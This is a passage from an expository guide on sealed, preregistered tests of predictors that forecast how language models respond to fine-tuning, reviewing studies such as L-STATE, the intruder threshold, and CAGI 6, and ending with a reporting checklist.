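6. Report every planned run, including any that crashed or that someone dropped.

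A hash is a short code computed from a file. With the common method SHA-256, changing one digit of one forecast gives a different code, and nobody can feasibly construct another file with the same code. A builder who publishes the hash before training can therefore keep the forecasts private during training and later prove that they haven't changed.

A hash doesn't show when someone wrote the file. *Selecting LLM-Generated Hypotheses Raises Truth Beyond What an LLM Panel Expects* (2026) lists hashes and file times for 16 planning documents, but the times come from the researchers' own computer, so the paper presents the list as a record, not as proof. *Layered Mutability* (2026) acknowledges the same weakness in the dates of commits to a private repository. For *Luck Is Not Skill* (2026), the researchers had two independent services timestamp the hash of their plan.

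An outside timestamp proves only that the forecasts existed by a certain date. The builder could have secretly trained on the datasets before then. An independent supplier prevents this by releasing the datasets only after the builder has frozen the predictor, and by asking for the forecasts promptly. The builder could also have sealed ten sets of forecasts and revealed only the best. To prevent this, the builder should announce in one public place how many sets exist.

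A bug in the scoring script makes it difficult to score only once, so the builder should rehearse the whole procedure on old runs. If a bug still appears, *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) shows a reasonable way to handle it. The researchers found a flaw in their measurements after two sealed tests. Before reading any answers from the third test, they sealed an amendment that added corrected scoring and kept every original measure.

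Some results won't be clear passes or failures. *Natural Ungrokking* (2026) lists each registered prediction as passed, failed or unscoreable, and never reclassifies an unscoreable one. Its researchers also trained models with three extra random seeds and left them unexamined for a later test. *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* (2026) reports that, of 14 predictions about merging models, seven held, four failed and three had split results. It also reports how confident the researchers were in each prediction beforehand and preserves every version of the plan.

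*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) argues that preregistration is useful even when experiments are cheap enough for anyone to rerun, because low costs make it easier to keep trying until something works. It asks researchers to disclose how much they tried beforehand. The same argument applies to predictors, since refitting one on stored vectors takes minutes.

A test with predictions frozen in advance can still address the wrong question. *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (2023) warns that someone can register a poor measure of success or an unrepresentative dataset. If a vendor froze its forecasts for ten more datasets of bad advice, the test could be flawless and still be of little use to the hospital, whose data are discharge letters.

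### L-STATE and the choice of baseline

Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026), in *Target-Independent Micro-Interventions for Predicting Training Response Across Language-Model Families*, ran two sealed tests of a predictor called L-STATE. It forecasts how a checkpoint, a saved state of a model, will respond to its next short episode of training. Two checkpoints with the same scores today may respond differently, so Liu and colleagues measure the response directly:

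1. They make four copies of the checkpoint and train each on a different synthetic task, such as rewriting symbols or totalling the values in a table. Each episode uses 32 examples and eight training steps.
2. They measure how each copy changes in mathematics, code, science, reading and general text, by testing how well it predicts held-out text of each kind. The four episodes and five abilities give 20 numbers. Adding the checkpoint's five current abilities makes 25, which together are its L-STATE.
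3. From these, they forecast the five changes that would follow a short episode on real mathematics, code, science or reading questions.

They have two main ways of making the forecast. The "direct" method is a regression from the 20 measured changes to the five future ones. The "operator" method treats each real episode as a fixed mixture of the four synthetic ones. It learns the mixture's weights a from other base models and applies them to the new checkpoint's table of measured changes R:

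forecast = Ra.

Liu and colleagues developed these methods on 81 checkpoints from Qwen, Mistral and OLMo models, holding out one base-model family at a time. They then tested the methods on 27 checkpoints of GLM-4-9B and, later, 27 of Granite-3.1-8B. Before running the real episodes for each model, they froze 540 forecasts (five methods, 27 checkpoints and four real episodes) and 810 choices of which episode to run (five methods, 27 checkpoints and six goals, such as improving code). Each model's forecasts and choices are checked against only 108 training runs, all from that one base model.

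| Method | RMSE in development | RMSE on GLM | RMSE on Granite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current abilities only (the main baseline) | 9.987 | 1.339 | 1.172 |
| Average response of the other models | 7.895 | not reported | not reported |
| Average of the other models at the same point in training | 7.913 | 0.939 | 0.692 |
| All 25 numbers | 8.293 | 0.841 | 0.681 |
| Direct | 7.772 | 0.712 | 0.544 |
| Operator | 7.777 | 0.624 | 0.634 |
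| Direct or operator, depending on the episode | not reported | not reported | 0.554 |

The errors are measured in standard deviations of the fitting models' responses, so the columns aren't comparable. Mistral responded very differently from the other two models and accounts for 93% of the squared error in development for the method that uses all 25 numbers. In the sealed tests, Mistral was one of the fitting models, which probably made the standard deviations larger and the errors look smaller.

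The main baseline is weak, since forecasting the other models' average response beat it by a wide margin in development. There, the direct method cut squared error by 39.4% compared with the main baseline, but by only 3% compared with that average. On both sealed models, the best methods cut squared error by 78% compared with the main baseline.

Liu and colleagues don't report this average for the sealed models. The closest substitute is the other models' average at the same point in training. Compared with that substitute, the operator method had 56% less squared error on GLM, and the direct method had 38% less on Granite. The measurements therefore seem to help forecast the size of the response in a new base model.

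A shuffling test produced a less favourable result for one model. Liu and colleagues shuffled the measured changes among checkpoints of the same fitting model, then refitted the method that uses all 25 numbers. When they held out OLMo, about 60% of the shuffled versions did at least as well as the real one. The real version did clearly better than most shuffled ones on Qwen and Mistral.

### Once opened, a test becomes development data

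The operator method did best overall on GLM but failed on the science episode. It forecast the wrong direction for all 28 changes large enough to count, while the direct method got all 28 right. Liu and colleagues repeated the science episode four more times from every checkpoint, and the science score always moved in the same direction as before, so chance variation in a training run doesn't explain the failure. The weights the operator method had learned for science were unstable across the development models.

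After the failure on GLM, a new rule used, for each kind of episode, the method that had won in at least two of the three development families. That was the direct method for code and science, and the operator method for mathematics and reading. These choices relied only on results from the development families, but the failure on GLM had prompted the rule, so GLM could no longer test it fairly.

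The rule was not tested on GLM, but the published errors show that it would have had an RMSE of 0.586 there, better than either method alone. On Granite, where the rule was frozen in advance, its RMSE was 0.554, slightly worse than the direct method's 0.544. Using the direct method for everything would now be a reasonable proposal, but that idea comes from the Granite results, so testing it would require another base model.

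Researchers can use what they learn from one sealed test to design the next. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026) froze separate plans for several models in sequence, and later plans used lessons from earlier models. Each test was still fair because the plan was frozen before that model's held-out results were measured.

The forecasts of direction are less convincing than the forecasts of size. Liu and colleagues score them by balanced accuracy, which averages accuracy on rises and on falls for each ability, then averages across abilities. The operator method scored 0.754 on GLM, compared with 0.366 for the main baseline. But 169 of the 184 changes that counted were rises, and the published breakdown implies that all 15 falls were in mathematics and science. Always predicting a rise would have scored 1 on both code and reading and 0.5 on both mathematics and science, averaging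 0.75. On Granite, the operator method scored 0.657 and the main baseline 0.654. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −6.2 to +8.2 percentage points, so the test gives no good evidence of a gain.

Both tests held out a base model but used the same four kinds of real training data as in development, so they support claims about known kinds of data on a new model, not about new kinds of data. The benchmark of Chen and colleagues has mixed text collections, ten datasets written to cause particular failures, and six harmless datasets. A sealed version could hold out one of these kinds entirely.

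Liu and colleagues also sealed their forecasts themselves. Their program saved the forecasts with hashes and recorded that no real episodes had yet run, but no outsider held the data or confirmed the order of events. The four synthetic episodes take as many training steps as running all four real ones, so the method saves training steps only when there are more than four candidates.

### Expected results for 59 new cases

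Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *The Intruder Threshold*, labelled each new case with an expected result before running it. They study intruder dimensions, which are strong new directions in a fine-tuned weight matrix that have little in common with the original matrix's directions. Earlier work linked them to forgetting. Xie and Alanwar forecast how far one must scale an adapter up or down for the first intruder to appear in a given layer:

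s* = θ̄/(γσ₁(BA)).

Here θ̄ is a threshold computed from the original weights, γ is LoRA's scaling factor and σ₁(BA) is the adapter's largest singular value. The formula needs a finished adapter, so it can't forecast the full effect of a dataset before training.

A forecast counts as a hit if it is within a factor of two of the measured value. In the first study, Xie and Alanwar required hits on 70% of layers and a rank correlation of 0.6. Across 18 adapters, they got 82% and 0.66. The hit-rate target was easy to meet, since giving every layer its adapter's median measured value would have scored 83%. However, that median can only be calculated after the measurements are made, and it can't rank layers within an adapter. Xie and Alanwar also registered a claim that a certain mathematical condition would hold in at least 30% of layers, but it held in none.

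They then froze a list of 59 more cases, each labelled good, good-mid, mid or weak. Six were adapters made by other people, for which this batch measured only the point where forgetting began. The other 53 had these pooled results:

| Group | Hit rate |
|---|---|
| New base-model families | 0.84 |
| Other ranks, learning rates and adapter types | 0.81 |
| Other tasks | 0.80 |
| State-space and mixture-of-experts models | 0.96 |

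Labels like these are useful because researchers must say where they expect their method to do badly. OLMo-2, labelled mid, had hit rates of 0.69 and 0.70 in two new runs. Phi-4 was also labelled mid, but its rank correlations were 0.84 and 0.87, so the label was too cautious. Some cases are hard to score because Xie and Alanwar give no numerical range for each label. For example, one Mistral adapter labelled good had a hit rate of 0.84 but a rank correlation of only 0.49. A builder should instead write down a number or an interval for each case. Like Liu and colleagues, Xie and Alanwar kept their own records and used no outside registry.

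After seeing the first results, they also combined two versions of the threshold, which raised the average hit rate on their own adapters to 98%. They then tested the combination on the six outside adapters, which had played no part in choosing it, and got 99.7%.

### Registered claims that failed on new models

In *First-Order Predictable but Pairwise Fragile*, Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko (2026) tested whether some simple approximations hold for small weight changes around a fine-tuned model. They registered eight properties with pass marks, made their decisions on six development models, and ran the tests once on three held-out models. They later registered two forecasts and tested them on more models.

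| Claim | In development | On new models |
|---|---|---|
| The loss changes in proportion to a small step along its gradient. | 6 of 6 models passed | 3 of 3 passed |
| The gradient ranks small random changes by their effect on the loss. | 6 of 6 passed | 3 of 3 passed |
| The effects of two fine-tunings on activations add up. | 4 of 6 passed | 1 of 3 passed, below the required 2 |
| A formula forecasts how the order of two updates affects the loss. | its underlying calculation was nearly exact on the same data | failed in the usable cases |
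| One curvature measurement forecasts when order starts to matter. | perfect rank correlation across 7 models | undecided on 2 of 3, close on the third |

Without the held-out models, the claim that effects add up would have looked like a general finding, because it met the registered requirement in development.

The forecast about the order of updates shows how much reusing data can inflate a result. Fine-tuning a model on task A and then task B produces slightly different weights than fine-tuning it on B and then A, and a formula forecasts the direction of the difference. When Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko computed the formula and the updates from the same examples, the forecast and actual directions had a cosine of 0.9987. When they used separate examples from the same tasks, the median cosine was 0.043. The forecasts of the effect on the loss had an R² of −560, so forecasting no effect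 would have been far more accurate.

The plan allowed at most 25% of cases to need a step size outside a set range, but 73 of 120 (61%) did, so the test was formally invalid rather than a clear failure. The reported negative results come from the remaining 47 cases, and a better choice of step size might still change the result.

They also admit that one registered test couldn't fail. The test was whether 32 or fewer directions could account for most of the variation among 32 gradients, but 32 gradients span at most 31 directions once their average is subtracted. A builder can catch this kind of mistake by running the scoring script on random numbers before registering the plan and checking that they don't pass.

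Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko dropped one planned model, an 8-billion-parameter version of Tulu, before scoring because its tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) failed to run. They disclose this, so readers can see that the result didn't influence the decision. They also acknowledge that their registration was partial. The dated document set the properties and pass marks, but many details of the measurements existed only in the code.

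### CAGI 6: waiting for the answers

Geneticists have run something close to a sealed test on a much larger scale. In the sixth round of the Critical Assessment of Genome Interpretation (CAGI), a series of prediction challenges, teams scored possible missense variants throughout the human genome. The challenge closed in October 2021. Rastogi, Chung and colleagues (2025) then tested the predictions on 10,456 variants that clinics and researchers had classified between November 2021 and April 2023, and reported the results in *Critical assessment of missense variant effect predictors on disease-relevant variant data*.

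They removed any variant whose label was already public in three major databases before the close. They also removed variants in the same codon, the three DNA letters that code for one building block of a protein, as one of these. The equivalent for fine-tuning is removing sibling datasets. The analysts didn't know which team had made which submission until they had finished.

Only 12 of the 60 programs they compared were submissions to the challenge. They gathered the other predictions separately, some after the challenge closed, and checked that the programs hadn't trained on later disease labels. For one group, they relied on the developers' assurance of this.

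Despite these precautions, a crude baseline still reached an AUC of 0.74, compared with 0.92 for the best programs. The baseline gave every variant in a gene the same score, which was the share of that gene's earlier variants known to cause disease. When Rastogi and colleagues balanced the labels within each gene, many programs did worse, but those not trained on disease labels did not. Waiting for new labels therefore doesn't remove the type 2 circularity described earlier, so a sealed test on new fine-tuning runs still needs new dataset families.

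Rastogi and colleagues couldn't rule out two other kinds of leakage. Some labels may have appeared earlier in research papers or specialised databases, where a program's developers could have found them. Experts may also have used the programs' predictions when assigning the later labels, because clinical guidelines allow such predictions as evidence for classifying a variant. The test would then overstate a program's accuracy, because its predictions had helped determine the labels.

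The same could happen with fine-tuning if the people judging a model's answers know the forecast, or if a developer repairs every dataset the predictor flags before training on it. Publishing only a hash of the forecasts, and keeping the forecasts themselves secret until the supplier has measured every outcome, prevents both.

### What to report

The table lists the information needed to determine which claim a test supports. The examples come from an invented report on the predictor the hospital is considering.

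| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| What was new | ten dataset families the vendor had never used, on a base model it had |
| When the vendor fixed the forecasts | 12 March, with a hash stamped by an outside service; training began on 15 March |
| Who did what | the hospital chose the datasets, trained the models and scored the forecasts |
| Earlier tests | one earlier sealed test, after which the vendor changed the layer |
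| Planned, finished and dropped runs | 30 planned, 28 finished, two crashed; all 30 forecasts are public |
| Baselines on the same runs | RMSE of 6 points for the predictor, 7 for a language model reading the data and 9 for the mean outcome |
| Uncertainty | the lead of 1 point over the language model has an interval of −1 to 3, resampling whole families |
| Changes after sealing | one: the scoring script had skipped empty answers, so the report gives both scores |
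| Failures | the largest errors were on two families of translated text |
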